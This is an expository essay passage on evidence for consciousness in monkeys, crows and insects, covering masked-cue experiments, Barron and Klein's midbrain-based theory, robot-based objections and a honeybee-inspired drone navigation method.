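A star that lasts 250 milliseconds is a much stronger signal than one that lasts 17. A monkey's brain might have a fast reflex that turns the eyes towards any flash, and a slower process that can learn rules but needs a stronger signal to start. A brief star would then trigger only the reflex, so the monkey would look the wrong way. A long star would trigger both, and the learned rule would override the reflex. This explains everything the monkeys did without referring to experience.

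A robot could also respond in opposite ways to brief and long cues. A camera that takes 60 frames a second would catch a 17-millisecond star in one frame and a 250-millisecond star in about 15. An engineer could program the robot to turn away from a star that lasts at least ten frames and towards any shorter one. The robot would get nearly every brief trial wrong and nearly every long trial right, a cleaner double dissociation than the monkeys produced.

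Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to rule out signal strength as the explanation in people. Partway through the guessing game, they told some players about the hidden stars. Many of them then reported seeing the stars, and did almost as well as they had with stars shown for longer. The display hadn't changed, so the strength of the signal on the screen can't explain the improvement.

But the strength of the signal in the brain might, because people who know that a star is coming will probably pay more attention to the places where it could appear, and attention can amplify the brain's response to a faint stimulus. The brief stars weren't too brief to see, since people who expected them saw them. "Unseen" here means that unsuspecting players said they saw nothing. *To look or not to look* reports a similar problem with 16-millisecond cues. People could identify the cues' positions more often than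 chance, so they may have been partly aware of the cues.

Hampton mainly objects that nobody has explained why looking away from a star should require consciousness, when people can learn grammatical patterns and complex movements unconsciously. Hampton offers Ben-Haim and colleagues one possible theory, that only conscious thought can override an automatic response. That seems too strong, because Crump and Birch cite an experiment in which masked stop signals still inhibited people's movements. Perhaps consciousness is needed to learn a new way of overriding a reflex but not to apply a familiar one. This would fit the monkeys' failure to learn from the brief stars, but it would need its own evidence.

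### Crows that report a faint light

The best-known evidence of the other kind, from recordings inside the brain, comes from carrion crows. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) looked for neurons whose responses depended on whether a bird reported a light, not just on how bright the light was.

They trained two crows. On half of the trials a grey square flashed on a screen, and on the other half the screen stayed blank. After a delay of 2.5 seconds, a red or blue square told the crow how to answer:

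| What the crow had to report | After a red square | After a blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square appeared | Move the head | Keep still |
| No grey square | Keep still | Move the head |

The two colours separate the report from the movement. If the crows had always moved their heads to report a grey square, neurons active during the delay might just have been preparing the movement. With two colours, a crow couldn't know until the end of the delay whether it would have to move or keep still.

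The training took 26,000 trials for one bird and 41,000 for the other. When the grey square was easy to see, the crows were almost always right. The researchers then made the square fainter until the crows reported it only about half the time. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the bird brain that does much the same job as the prefrontal cortex in mammals.

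Some of the neurons responded to the intensity of the square, regardless of what the crow later reported. Others fired at different rates for equally faint squares, depending on whether the crow later reported a square or a blank screen. According to *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, the response to intensity peaked about 225 milliseconds after the square appeared, and the activity linked to the report came between about 380 and 1,000 milliseconds. The activity linked to the report also occurred on blank trials when the crow mistakenly reported a square.

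*The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021) concludes that a bird's brain can carry out the computations for consciousness in a similar way to a primate's. But neurons that predict a report better than the stimulus does aren't very surprising in themselves. When a smoke alarm receives only just enough smoke to set it off, random fluctuations in its circuit will sometimes trigger it and sometimes not, so the circuit's voltage predicts the alarm better than the amount of smoke does. The crow's neurons also keep the result for a couple of seconds and can lead to either of two responses. That may require a kind of memory, but whether it requires experience is a separate question.

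The delay is the best reason to think that the crow's response might be a report of conscious experience. Crump and Birch note that people seem able to link two events across a gap of this length only when they are conscious of them. But tens of thousands of trials are enough to make almost any response automatic, and an automatic response is less convincing as a report. Crump and Birch would be more persuaded if a crow could report the light in a way that nobody had trained.

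*Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) describes a second study with the same task, which found one group of neurons that signalled the presence of the square and another that signalled its absence. The "absence" neurons could reflect a crow's awareness that nothing was there. They could instead represent the crow's decision, since "no square" was one of the two answers that earned a reward.

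### Cognition without proof of experience

In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, Gutfreund (2024) makes this objection to the crow study and a related one to the monkey study. In Gutfreund's view, the crows made what neuroscientists call a perceptual decision, which means they chose between two answers using uncertain evidence. In any such decision, the same evidence can lead to either answer, so something in the brain must differ between the two outcomes. If that difference were enough to show consciousness, every animal that makes choices would be conscious. Researchers had already found such activity in other species without claiming it was a sign of consciousness. One of Gutfreund's examples comes from the superior colliculus of monkeys, a brain structure that may also guide the hand or eye in blindsight.

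Gutfreund objects that the monkey study is circular. Ben-Haim and colleagues take the response to stars shown for longer as a sign of awareness because people who respond this way say they saw the star. But the experiment was supposed to find out whether an animal that responds like a person also feels as a person does.

This is right about what the experiment can prove, but an argument from analogy isn't necessarily circular. Each of us relies on one when we assume that other people have experiences, because we observe only their behaviour, including what they say. Gutfreund points out that learned responses without awareness are "equally consistent with the observations". The hypothesis that everyone else is a zombie is also equally consistent with what we observe, but hardly anyone considers it equally *probable*. The strength of the analogy depends on how similar the animal is to us,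 in which respects, and whether those respects have anything to do with experience.

More similarities would not satisfy Gutfreund, who thinks science can never answer the question. Hampton is less pessimistic, reasoning that if consciousness has effects and some behaviour can't occur without it, then observing that behaviour would be enough to infer consciousness. But Hampton finds it difficult to identify such a behaviour, because we can imagine an unconscious machine doing almost anything a conscious person does.

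### What shared ancestry adds

The two-process explanation works for monkeys, but it would also work for people if they couldn't talk. In people, the process that lets them learn to look away goes together with reported awareness. Macaques are close relatives with similar visual systems, and they show the same pattern in the same task at the same cue durations. It is simpler to suppose that both species inherited one mechanism than that each evolved its own. If the mechanism is the same, anyone who thinks it comes with experience in people but not in monkeys has to explain why.

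This seems to be a good argument, although it isn't conclusive. Experience could depend on something our ancestors acquired after they split from the ancestors of macaques, such as an ability to represent one's own mental states. Crump and Birch, who had no serious doubts that monkeys are conscious, find the analogy persuasive only given the similarity between human and monkey brains. That similarity already makes it extremely plausible that monkeys are conscious, so the experiment adds least where the argument from ancestry is strongest.

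The argument is weaker for crows. The University of Tübingen's *tuebingen researchers show conscious processes in birds brains for the first time* quotes Nieder as saying that the last common ancestors of crows and people lived 320 million years ago. Nieder thinks conscious perception may have existed then and been passed down, or may have evolved separately in the two lines. If crows and people inherited it, it is probably widespread, because their common ancestor was also an ancestor of every living reptile, bird and mammal. If it evolved twice, we can't use common descent to argue that the crow's neurons work like ours.

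We can't decide between these from anatomy. Maldarelli and Güntürkün report that the sensory areas of the bird brain have layers and columns rather like those of our cortex, but that the nidopallium caudolaterale doesn't. It does have the connections that global workspace theory requires, because it is one of a few hubs that are densely connected with each other and with more specialised areas. *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale* confirms that it receives signals from several senses. But Maldarelli and Güntürkün think that two rival theories could also explain the recordings. On one, experience arises when signals loop back within the sensory areas, so the crow might already see the square before the nidopallium caudolaterale becomes involved. On the other, experience depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and the recordings might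 show only that the crow is doing its task.

Insects separated from vertebrates more than 500 million years ago, and Tamietto and colleagues think the similarities between insect visual systems and ours probably result from convergent evolution. Convergent evolution can produce very different mechanisms for the same function, as it did with the wings of bees and birds. So if a bee was drawn to brief cues and learned to avoid long ones, that would show that bees have two processes that produce these responses, but it would be much weaker evidence that the second process resembles ours in whatever respect matters for experience.

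The appeal to common descent doesn't apply to machines. The robot with the camera produces the right pattern because an engineer wrote two rules, and nobody would suggest that the ten-frame rule makes it aware of the star. Tamietto and colleagues mention a computer model of the superior colliculus that developed some features of blindsight, such as a preference for coarse visual detail, without anyone programming them in. Those features don't show whether the model has any experience at all.

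Ancestry is useful mainly because it lets us guess at a mechanism we can't see. We can often examine a machine's mechanism directly, so a functionalist could ignore the machine's origin and check whether it has the right organisation. But that would require a theory of what the right organisation is, which Hampton says we lack.

### Using brains and behaviour to check each other

Crump and Birch point out that the crow and monkey studies each depend on an assumption that the other kind of research could test. The crow study depends on the behavioural assumption that a trained head movement is a report of experience. The monkey study depends on the assumption that an explanation excluded in people is also excluded in monkeys, which is reasonable only if human and monkey brains work in similar ways. Crump and Birch therefore want neural and behavioural researchers to test each other's assumptions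 in a single coordinated programme.

In the behavioural half, the experimenter would first vary the cue's duration in small steps. Suppose an animal is drawn to the cue whenever it lasts less than 50 milliseconds, and suddenly becomes able to learn from it above that duration. The experimenter would then look for the same threshold in other abilities that seem to depend on conscious perception in people, such as learning that a stimulus predicts something that follows after a gap, or quickly unlearning a rule when it reverses.

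If a stronger signal merely made each task easier, there would be no obvious reason for every task to have the same threshold duration. The more tasks that shared the threshold, the harder it would be to explain by signal strength alone. Crump and Birch think such a shared threshold would be convincing evidence even in a bee, crab or octopus.

If several tasks shared the same threshold, that would suggest they have something in common. But that might be an unconscious bottleneck, such as a short-term memory that only strong enough signals can enter. If every task required the monkey to hold the cue in this memory, they would all share its threshold. People usually report being aware of what enters such a memory, but inferring awareness in monkeys from this would again rely on a link known only from human reports.

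Brain recordings could then strengthen or weaken the case for conscious perception in animals. If a crow's report had a neural basis much like a person's, the case for crows would be stronger. But researchers might discover that hidden stimuli can produce the same "report", which would undermine the crow study, or that an animal with a clear threshold processes even visible stimuli completely differently from mammals. Crump and Birch admit it would be difficult to say whether such an animal had another form of conscious perception or two kinds of unconscious processing. They also hope animals could help test theories of human consciousness. If some species could report what it perceives but had no mechanism for broadcasting information across its brain, this would count against global workspace theory.

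Yale Daily News' *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys* reported in 2021 that the researchers had first tried the experiments on dogs, were still working with dogs, and planned to test fish. As of late 2026, there appear to be no published results for dogs or fish, and no independent replication in monkeys.

One obstacle is that hiding a stimulus is harder in some species than in others. *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats* describes the problem, which arises even though rats are mammals with a layered cortex like ours. Dell, Arabzadeh and Price (2019) then compared the two species directly in *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats*. Experimenters would have to work out from scratch how to hide a cue from bees, although Robert, Callendret and Nityananda (2026), in *Testing Bottom-up Cuing Effects on Target Detection and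 Discrimination in Bumblebees*, have already adapted two primate attention tasks for bumblebees.

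## The insect brain and the objection from robots

Working out how to hide a cue from a bee could take years, but in 2016 the neurobiologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that we needn't wait. They said that what neuroscientists already know about the insect brain gives us good reason to think insects have experiences. Their argument relies on how an insect keeps track of where it is and which way it is facing.

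### A ring of neurons that works as a compass

The central complex lies in the middle of the insect brain, and in fruit flies one part of it is shaped like a ring. Different neurons around the ring correspond to different headings. At any moment, the neurons in one part of the ring are active and the rest are nearly silent. If the fly turns 90 degrees, the active spot moves a quarter of the way around the ring.

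Seelig and Jayaraman observed this in experiments published in 2015. They fixed a fly's head under a microscope and let it walk on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen whose picture moved as the fly turned. The active spot followed the fly's heading relative to the picture. In darkness, the spot stayed where it was while the fly stood still and still moved when the fly turned. However, it gradually drifted away from the true heading.

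The ring has only one active spot because neighbouring neurons excite each other while broader inhibition silences the rest. Two other groups of neurons move the spot. Both receive input from the spot and signals about the fly's turning, but one group connects back to the ring a step further clockwise and the other a step further anticlockwise. A left turn strengthens activity in one group and a right turn in the other, so the spot shifts in the corresponding direction.

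Each turn signal is slightly wrong, and the errors build up until something outside the fly corrects them. Landmarks can do this because neurons that respond to what the fly sees connect to the ring, and these connections change until a particular view corresponds to a particular position of the spot. Polarised light from the sky can also correct the errors. The atmosphere polarises sunlight, making its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and the pattern across the sky depends on where the sun is. Many insects can detect this pattern in a patch of blue sky even when a cloud hides the sun. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, list polarised light among several kinds of spatial information that reach the central complex, along with the sight of moving objects and signals from the body about its posture.

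### Adding up the way home

An insect needs to know distances as well as directions to find its way home. Flying bees judge distance largely by how much the scene moves past them. Path integration adds up the directions and distances travelled to keep a running estimate of the way home.

Suppose a bee flies 30 m east from its nest and then 40 m north. To get back it has to go 30 m west and 40 m south, and it can do both at once by flying in a straight line:

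distance home = √(30² + 40²) = 50 m

direction home = arctan(30/40) ≈ 37° west of south

The bee has flown 70 m, but the nest is 50 m away, roughly to the south-west. The bee can return by a shorter route it has never taken.

In 2017 Stone and colleagues proposed a way for the bee's central complex to do this sum, in a model based on its anatomy. In a simplified version, there are eight groups of neurons, each with a preferred direction and a running total. For every metre the bee flies, each group adds the cosine of the angle between the bee's heading and the group's preferred direction. That is 1 for a metre straight along the preferred direction, 0 for a metre at right angles to it and −1 for a metre the opposite way. After the flight in the example, the totals are:

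| Preferred direction | N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 40 | 49.5 | 30 | −7.1 | −40 | −49.5 | −30 | 7.1 |

The totals rise and fall smoothly around the compass, with a peak between north and north-east, directly away from the nest. To go home, the bee turns until its heading is opposite the peak, then flies until all the totals are back to zero. (Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so real ones would have to count up and down from a middle level.)

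Suppose the bee's compass is wrong by 5° during the second leg, so the bee flies slightly west of north while its neurons register due north. It ends up 26.5 m east and 39.8 m north of the nest, but its totals still correspond to 30 m and 40 m. If a landmark then corrects the compass and the bee flies the 50 m home, it will miss the nest by about 3.5 m. If the compass is right on the way out and wrong by 5° on the way back, the bee will miss by 2 × 50 × sin 2.5°, or about 4.4 m. The miss grows in proportion to the distance, so a bee returning from 1 km away would miss by 87 m.

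A constant compass error of 5° does no harm, because the bee's idea of north is wrong in the same way going out and coming back, so it still arrives at the nest. A compass used for path integration therefore needs to be consistent more than accurate. Brief random errors also matter little, because they mostly cancel. If the heading error has a standard deviation of 5° and changes independently every metre, the bee will typically be only about 0.6 m off to one side after 50 m. Slow drift, which the fly's ring shows in the dark, is more dangerous.

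A phone with a compass and a step counter could do this arithmetic, so it isn't obvious why a brain region that does it should have anything to do with experience.

### Merker's theory of the midbrain

Barron and Klein connect the two because of the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory about people. Merker thinks the basis of experience is in the midbrain and neighbouring structures beneath the cortex. These include the superior colliculus, whose cells combine signals from sight and hearing.

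Merker starts from a problem that every moving animal with good eyes has to solve. When you turn your head, the image of the room sweeps across your eyes, but the room doesn't seem to move. Your brain has to separate the changes your movement causes from changes in the world. Klein and Barron explain that doing this once, in a single model that draws on all the spatial senses, is more efficient than doing it separately for each sense. It is also more accurate, because different senses carry different information about how the body is moving.

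The animal also has to choose what to do, so the midbrain and nearby brain regions combine the model of the surroundings with signals about the body's needs and memories of what has been good or bad. The result is a model of the animal in its surroundings, in which food matters more when the animal is hungry. Since the model places everything relative to the animal, it amounts to a point of view, and Merker thinks this makes experience possible.

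Barron and Klein applied the theory to insects in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal can have experiences without reflecting on them or being able to report them.
2. In people, the capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and neighbouring structures, and not on the cortex.
3. These structures are enough for that capacity because they model the moving body in its surroundings, weighted by the body's needs.
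4. The insect brain produces a model of the same kind.
5. So insects have the capacity for experience.

The claim about the cortex is more plausible if one separates the capacity to have experiences from their contents. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of content, such as colour. But Klein and Barron argue that being conscious *at all* does not reliably depend on any part of the cortex, whereas damage to the midbrain can abolish consciousness. They add that many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex.

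To support the comparison with insects, they match up the jobs that different parts of the two kinds of brain do:

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body and the things around it | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Changing responses through learning | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Signalling needs such as hunger | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
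| Settling the competition between possible actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

Insect and human brain structures look nothing alike, and a honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, compared with a person's 86 billion. Klein and Barron think the number of neurons matters only if it affects how the brain is organised. Barron says in *Insects could shed light on evolution of consciousness* that the insect brain is "doing the same job".

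Merker himself had left insects out in 2007. He relied on an older account in which the insect's head gathers information but clusters of neurons along the body choose the actions. That account owed a good deal to a walking robot that the engineer Rodney Brooks had built on the same plan. Klein and Barron reply that it is out of date, because small, specific lesions near the central complex can stop an insect from starting any movement of its own. (Some control is still local, since a headless cockroach can learn to keep a leg up.)

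Klein and Barron's criterion also excludes some animals. A box jellyfish has no centre that combines its senses, and each of its sense organs steers the muscles nearby. A nematode worm does combine its senses centrally, and its hunger affects the result, but it cannot sense where things are. A starving worm moves around more, in random directions, while a hungry ant or bee goes back to where it found food before, even if the food has gone. Klein and Barron also exclude plants and, "as far as we know", every machine built by 2016.

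### Adamo's robots and a machine with six legs

In *Subjective experience in insects*, the biologist Shelley Adamo (2016) called Klein and Barron's definition of experience "unusually liberal" and objected that someone could use it to argue that some modern robots have experiences. Many robot vacuum cleaners, for example, map the rooms they clean, locate themselves on the map and allow for their own turns. When the battery runs low, they stop cleaning and go back to the charger. Together, these abilities look like a model of a moving body in its surroundings, weighted by a need.

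Adamo also argued that natural selection would be less likely to favour experience in insects than in mammals, because any extra neurons it required would take up a larger share of an insect's brain. If experience took 10,000 extra neurons, for example, they would be about 1 per cent of a bee's brain but only about one part in nine million of a person's. This argument assumes that experience requires neurons in addition to those that do the modelling. Klein and Barron think experience comes with the modelling, which the bee needs anyway.

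In *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, Cruse and Schilling (2016) discussed reaCog, a network they had developed to control a six-legged walking robot using principles from insect studies. Possible actions compete in the network, which also contains a model of the robot's body. It can plan ahead and find new solutions to problems, which they said nobody had yet shown in insects. They argued that, by Barron and Klein's criteria, reaCog should have experiences. They thought it did have some access consciousness, since it can use information flexibly. But they saw no basis for inferring that it feels anything, because nobody knows what kind of activity produces feeling.

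They also doubted that insects have the unified model that Barron and Klein describe. On their account, ants and bees can navigate with fairly simple, separate memories, such as one for the direction and distance of a feeding site and others for what to do when they see a familiar view. If that is right, the robot meets the criterion for experience better than the bee does.

Cruse and Schilling based their other objection on research with people. In a classic experiment, participants learn to press a button when a single square appears, but not when two squares appear on either side of where it would be. If the single square then flashes for about 30 milliseconds and the two squares follow, participants say they saw only the two squares, but they press the button anyway. They concluded that we can't infer experience from function even in people. But pressing a button is a much simpler function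 than modelling one's body in space, so the experiment doesn't show that such modelling can happen without experience.

In *Insect consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2016) gave a single reply to 19 commentaries, including Adamo's and Cruse and Schilling's. They suspected that some critics were impressed by how easily we can imagine the functions without the feeling, and expected science to show eventually where such imaginings go wrong. They thought others were relying on Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a "higher" process when a "lower" one will do. The rule counts against insect experience only if experience is a higher process, but Klein and Barron think experience is old and widespread.

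Adamo also wondered what a robot would gain from feeling pain. Klein and Barron replied that pain lets an animal weigh an injury against its other needs, which a withdrawal reflex can't do. This answer is weak, since the nematodes they exclude also weigh danger against food.

They never explained what reaCog lacks. They argued that if people and insects process information in fundamentally the same way, both must have the capacity for experience. By the same reasoning, any robot that processes information in this way would have that capacity too. They said that the function should be closely tied to problems living things faced as they evolved, but a robot that walks across a room faces several of the same problems.

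Klein and Barron gave a fuller answer in *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025). They now describe the basis of experience as a process, π, that turns sensory signals, bodily needs and learned values into a common form. The brain can use this form to estimate how good each possible action would be. In insects, the central complex and the mushroom bodies carry out π together, so what a bee has learned about a flower affects whether the bee steers towards it. The common form doesn't have to be a map, which partly answers Cruse and Schilling's doubts about insects.

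A robot could solve the same problems by some other process and have no experience. Klein and Barron think that room-cleaning robots probably don't carry out π. They note that most current reward-learning systems pass information mainly in one direction, whereas brains have many feedback loops. Some artificial networks also have feedback loops, so these can't be the whole difference. Klein and Barron leave open whether any non-biological system carries out π.

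This protects the theory from Adamo's robots but weakens the case for insects. Klein and Barron call π "as yet unknown", so nobody can check whether a vacuum cleaner lacks it or a bee has it. They originally included the bee because it locates itself and weighs its needs, but they now regard that description as too abstract when it fits a robot. They need a description specific enough to exclude the vacuum cleaner but general enough to cover bees and people, whose circuits are very different.

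### What an unfeeling robot would prove

People use robots as an objection to almost any sign of experience in insects. Birch describes the usual form of the argument. The critic grants that insects do many impressive things, but adds that we could design a robot to do them and wouldn't think it was conscious as a result. Applied to finding the way home, the argument is:

1. An engineer can build a robot that finds its way home.
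2. The robot feels nothing.
3. So something can find its way home without feeling anything.
4. So a bee's finding its way home is no evidence that it feels anything.

It is hard to prove that the robot vacuum cleaner feels nothing. Nearly everyone believes it, but we can't observe the absence of feeling. Knowing how the machine works doesn't prove that absence either, as with the severed spinal cord. Someone confident in Barron and Klein's original theory could conclude that the vacuum cleaner has a faint sort of experience. It seems more reasonable to doubt the theory and remain confident that the vacuum cleaner feels nothing. But we would have much less reason for that confidence with a robot that copied an entire bee brain, neuron by neuron.

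Even if the robot feels nothing, the final step is a mistake. The robot would show that homing is not *sufficient* for experience, but homing could still be evidence of experience in an animal. Similarly, a smoke machine in a theatre shows that smoke can occur without fire, but smoke above a forest is still evidence of fire because smoke machines are rare in forests.

As with learned avoidance, the strength of the evidence depends on how often animals without experience would have the ability. The robot is weak evidence about this, because an engineer chose the ability in advance and could use any mechanism that worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of animals with experience and 20 per cent of those without it could find their way home. Learning that bees can do this would then raise someone's confidence that bees have experiences from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent.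 If they changed the 20 per cent to 30 because of the robot, their confidence would still rise to 75 per cent.

A robot would be more informative if it worked the same way as the insect. If engineers copied the circuits a bee uses to get home, and we somehow knew that the copy felt nothing, we couldn't take the bee's use of those circuits as a sign of feeling. Barron and Klein claim that a certain kind of model is *enough* for experience, so a single unfeeling robot with such a model would refute them. But someone who treats navigation as a marker, a sign that makes experience more probable without proving it, can accept that such robots exist.

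### People without a working cortex

Critics have pointed to blindsight as evidence that the theory is wrong about people. Blindsight patients have intact midbrains, so if they are right that they see nothing in part of their visual field, a working midbrain isn't enough for visual experience.

Klein and Barron answer that these patients have lost some of the contents of experience but kept the capacity for it. They take no position on whether structures below the cortex are enough for any particular visual experience in people. Their answer is consistent, but it leaves a gap in the case for insects. When the patient TN walked round a box that he said he couldn't see, some part of his brain was modelling where the box was. If modelling the box's position didn't make him experience it, we need to know what else would make a bee experience a flower, given that bees have no cortex.

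Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, add that removing the superior colliculus from rodents and primates has only modest effects on visual consciousness, whereas people who lose their primary visual cortex become blind. This is a problem for the view that we see with the colliculus, but less so for Barron and Klein, who attribute the capacity for experience to several structures working together.

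Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. He interviewed carers and analysed thousands of their emails. The children turned towards things, seemed to recognise familiar people and responded emotionally to their brothers and sisters. We would readily take such behaviour in a healthy child as a sign of experience.

However, most of these children have some cortex left, in varying amounts. Birch reports the objection that the remaining cortex may be responsible for any experience they have. Key and colleagues point out that the cortex can reorganise itself after early damage, and that children with neither a cortex nor a midbrain still show many reflexes, so a response isn't enough to show that a child feels something. These are objections to using the children as proof that the midbrain is sufficient for experience, but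 they don't justify treating the children as if they felt nothing.

Barron and Klein also cite brain scans of people waking from anaesthesia, in which structures deep in the brain resumed activity early. But part of the cortex, the anterior cingulate, also became active. Klein and Barron stress how little cortical activity there was. Birch replies that even a little means the scans don't show consciousness without the cortex. The researchers who did the scans also counted people as conscious when they opened their eyes on command, which unconscious people sometimes do.

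Klein and Barron say that their argument doesn't require that people can be conscious without a cortex. They think the cortex may have taken over functions that the midbrain performed in our distant ancestors. If so, cortical damage could end all experience in a person, even though an animal that never had a cortex has some. This would reconcile the theory with almost any result from human patients, but it would also mean that those results could no longer show that a midbrain is enough for consciousness.

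### Birch's dilemma of demandingness

Birch thinks this difficulty is a special case of one that affects any attempt to apply a theory of human consciousness to animals. He calls it the dilemma of demandingness.

Global workspace theory has fairly good support in healthy adults, because experimenters can compare brain activity with what people say they saw. This evidence shows at most that a full human workspace is enough for consciousness. A human workspace broadcasts to the systems for speech, planning and understanding other minds, among many others, and no other animal has all of them. We could require fewer of these systems, but the theory gives us no way to decide which ones are necessary. If any kind of broadcast were enough, very simple robots would be conscious. To find out which systems are necessary, we would already need to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious.

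Merker's condition for consciousness is easy enough for a bee to meet. But to show that meeting it is sufficient, researchers have to study people who have little more than it requires, and those people can't report their experiences. So the evidence from people that a condition is sufficient is weaker when the condition is easier for animals to meet.

The roboticist Murray Shanahan argued that Klein and Barron's views are compatible with the core of global workspace theory, and they agreed that the two converge on some points. But combining the theories doesn't avoid the dilemma, because we would still have to decide how much of the workspace an insect needs. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, notes that insects might qualify if the workspace depends on how information is available, and probably don't if it requires prefrontal networks. Overgaard's own theory, which links consciousness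 to information available for action, makes insect experience very likely, but Overgaard still thinks Barron and Klein assume too much about where consciousness is in the human brain and how far we can generalise from it.

The dilemma prevents a theory from settling the question, but even a poorly supported theory can affect how confident we should be. Suppose someone thinks Merker's theory has a 20 per cent chance of being right and that, if it is, there is a 70 per cent chance that insects have the kind of model it requires. They should then give at least a 14 per cent probability to insects having experiences, since other theories may add to that figure. These numbers are invented, and a critic such as Key would choose much smaller ones.

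### Circuits that model their own processing

Key and colleagues propose that a brain feels a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. They think this awareness requires a hierarchy of circuits that predict what the brain's sensory processing will do next. They examined the pathways by which fruit flies respond to harmful stimuli and concluded that the necessary connections are missing. If they are right, fruit flies and insects with similar brains respond to injury without feeling pain.

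The insect brain makes predictions. When a fly turns, for example, a copy of the motor command cancels the image motion that the turn should produce. This predicts what will reach the eyes, but Key and colleagues require a further circuit that predicts how the brain will process that input.

Experience probably doesn't require this. Feeling a toothache doesn't seem to involve knowing anything about how one's brain processes signals from the tooth. Key and colleagues agree that experience doesn't depend on thinking about one's own mental states, so the awareness they mean must be more basic and automatic. Klein and Barron, replying to an earlier version of the argument, said that a network that observes the rest of the brain is too much like a little person watching a screen inside the head. They added that if feedback onto sensory areas is enough, insects have it.

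The robot objection applies to Key's condition as well as to Klein and Barron's, because an engineer could also give a robot a second network that predicts the activity of its vision network. But it weakens Key's position less, because Key and colleagues claim only that such circuits are necessary for experience, and a robot that had them and felt nothing wouldn't contradict that claim.

Key and colleagues say that they can't prove that insects feel nothing, and that their understanding of the insect nervous system may be incomplete. Three years after their paper, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, so they can now look for the missing circuits much more thoroughly. If the circuits are there, the argument against pain in flies fails. Their absence would be evidence against feeling only for people who already accept that feeling requires them.

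## A drone that navigates like a honeybee and a simulated fly brain

Besides using the fruit fly's wiring diagram to search for missing circuits, researchers can run it as a computer simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rules. Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, connected such a simulation to a virtual fly's body and showed the result in March 2026. Two months later, a team led by Delft University of Technology published research on a drone that finds its way home much as a honeybee does.

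The Delft team copied a function, the bee's plan for getting home, and carried it out with whatever sensors and software worked. Eon copied a fly's wiring, meaning which neuron connects to which, and hoped that the fly's behaviour would come with it. An engineer who copies a function knows what the machine should do and can choose the mechanism, while one who copies wiring has part of a mechanism and has to find out what it does.

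### Learning the way home

Before a honeybee first goes foraging, it makes one or more short flights around the hive. It can then fly far away and come back in a nearly straight line. For most of the return it relies on path integration, and near the hive it relies increasingly on what it sees. Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues based Bee-Nav, a navigation method for drones, on this behavior (*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, 2026).

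The drone starts with a learning flight, a series of widening loops that reach about 2.5 m from home in a small room and 6.3 m outdoors. It takes panoramic pictures with a camera aimed at a curved mirror, and it keeps track of where home is by path integration. One sensor measures how fast the ground slides past, a laser measures the drone's height (the ground seems to slide more slowly from higher up), and a gyroscope measures its turns. So for each picture, the drone has an estimate of where home is relative to the way it is facing. For example, if it is 4 m east of home and facing north, home is 4 m to its left, and if it then turns to face west, home is straight ahead.

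These pairs of pictures and estimates train a small neural network. The network estimates from a picture how far home is in front of the drone and how far to the side. These two numbers make up the "home vector". The training estimates come from path integration, so nobody has to supply home's true position. The drone doesn't need to see home either, and MAVLab's *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate* explains that home may be too small to see or hidden behind trees.

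Each picture covers all 360 degrees, so shifting it sideways produces the picture the drone would have taken facing another way. The software shifts each picture in one-degree steps and rotates the home vector to match, which turns 36 pictures into 12,960 training examples.

After training, the drone can fly a long, winding route. It comes straight back by path integration until, according to its own estimate, it is home. Usually it is somewhere nearby instead, and the network takes over. The drone takes a picture, turns in the direction the network gives and moves forward by

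step = 0.13 × estimated distance + 0.1 m

Then it takes another picture and repeats the process. From 5 m away, the first step is 0.75 m. With perfect estimates, the drone would be within half a metre of home after 11 steps.

The estimates contain errors because the teacher drifts. But a short enough step brings the drone closer to home whenever its direction is wrong by less than 90°. By the formula above, a drone that was wrong by 80° every time would still get closer with each step until it was about half a metre from home. In the team's indoor tests, the errors were mostly below 40°. The learning flight also starts at home and widens, so the drone collects the examples nearest home before much drift has built up. The remaining errors make the drone's path wind more, but it still gets home.

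### A small familiar patch

The network only has to cover the area where path integration is likely to leave the drone. Ou and colleagues estimated the size of that area by simulating 1,000 trips, each with three minutes of outward flight at 2 m per second. They drew one circle around home that contained 99 per cent of the places where the outward flights ended, and another that contained 99 per cent of the places where the returns ended. With drift like the real drone's, the second circle had 3.8 per cent of the area of the first, or about a fifth of its radius. With a good compass, it had 0.24 per cent of the area, or a twentieth of the radius. Rough estimates of the area were 3.4 per cent for honeybees and 7.6 per cent for desert ants. A referee noted in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that such percentages depend entirely on how much drift one assumes.

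The network can be small because it only has to learn a small area. The "compact" version has 868 adjustable numbers (3.4 kB), and a larger one has 10,820 (42 kB). A single panorama contains about a million numbers, so neither network could store even one of the pictures it learned from. The 42 kB network still did better than a simulated drone that kept all 147 pictures from its learning flight and looked for the three best matches at each step. In some simulated forests, the network brought the drone home from a distance of 2.5 times the radius of the area it had learned.

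In a 10 m by 10 m arena, the real drone came within half a metre of home on all 48 flights that tested the visual part alone. The team then tested complete trips:

| Trip | Network | Flights | Within 0.5 m of home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–110 m, four settings | 3.4 kB | 17 | 17 |
| Over 200 m, light wind | 42 kB | 5 | 4 |
| Over 200 m, strong wind | 42 kB | 4 | 2 |

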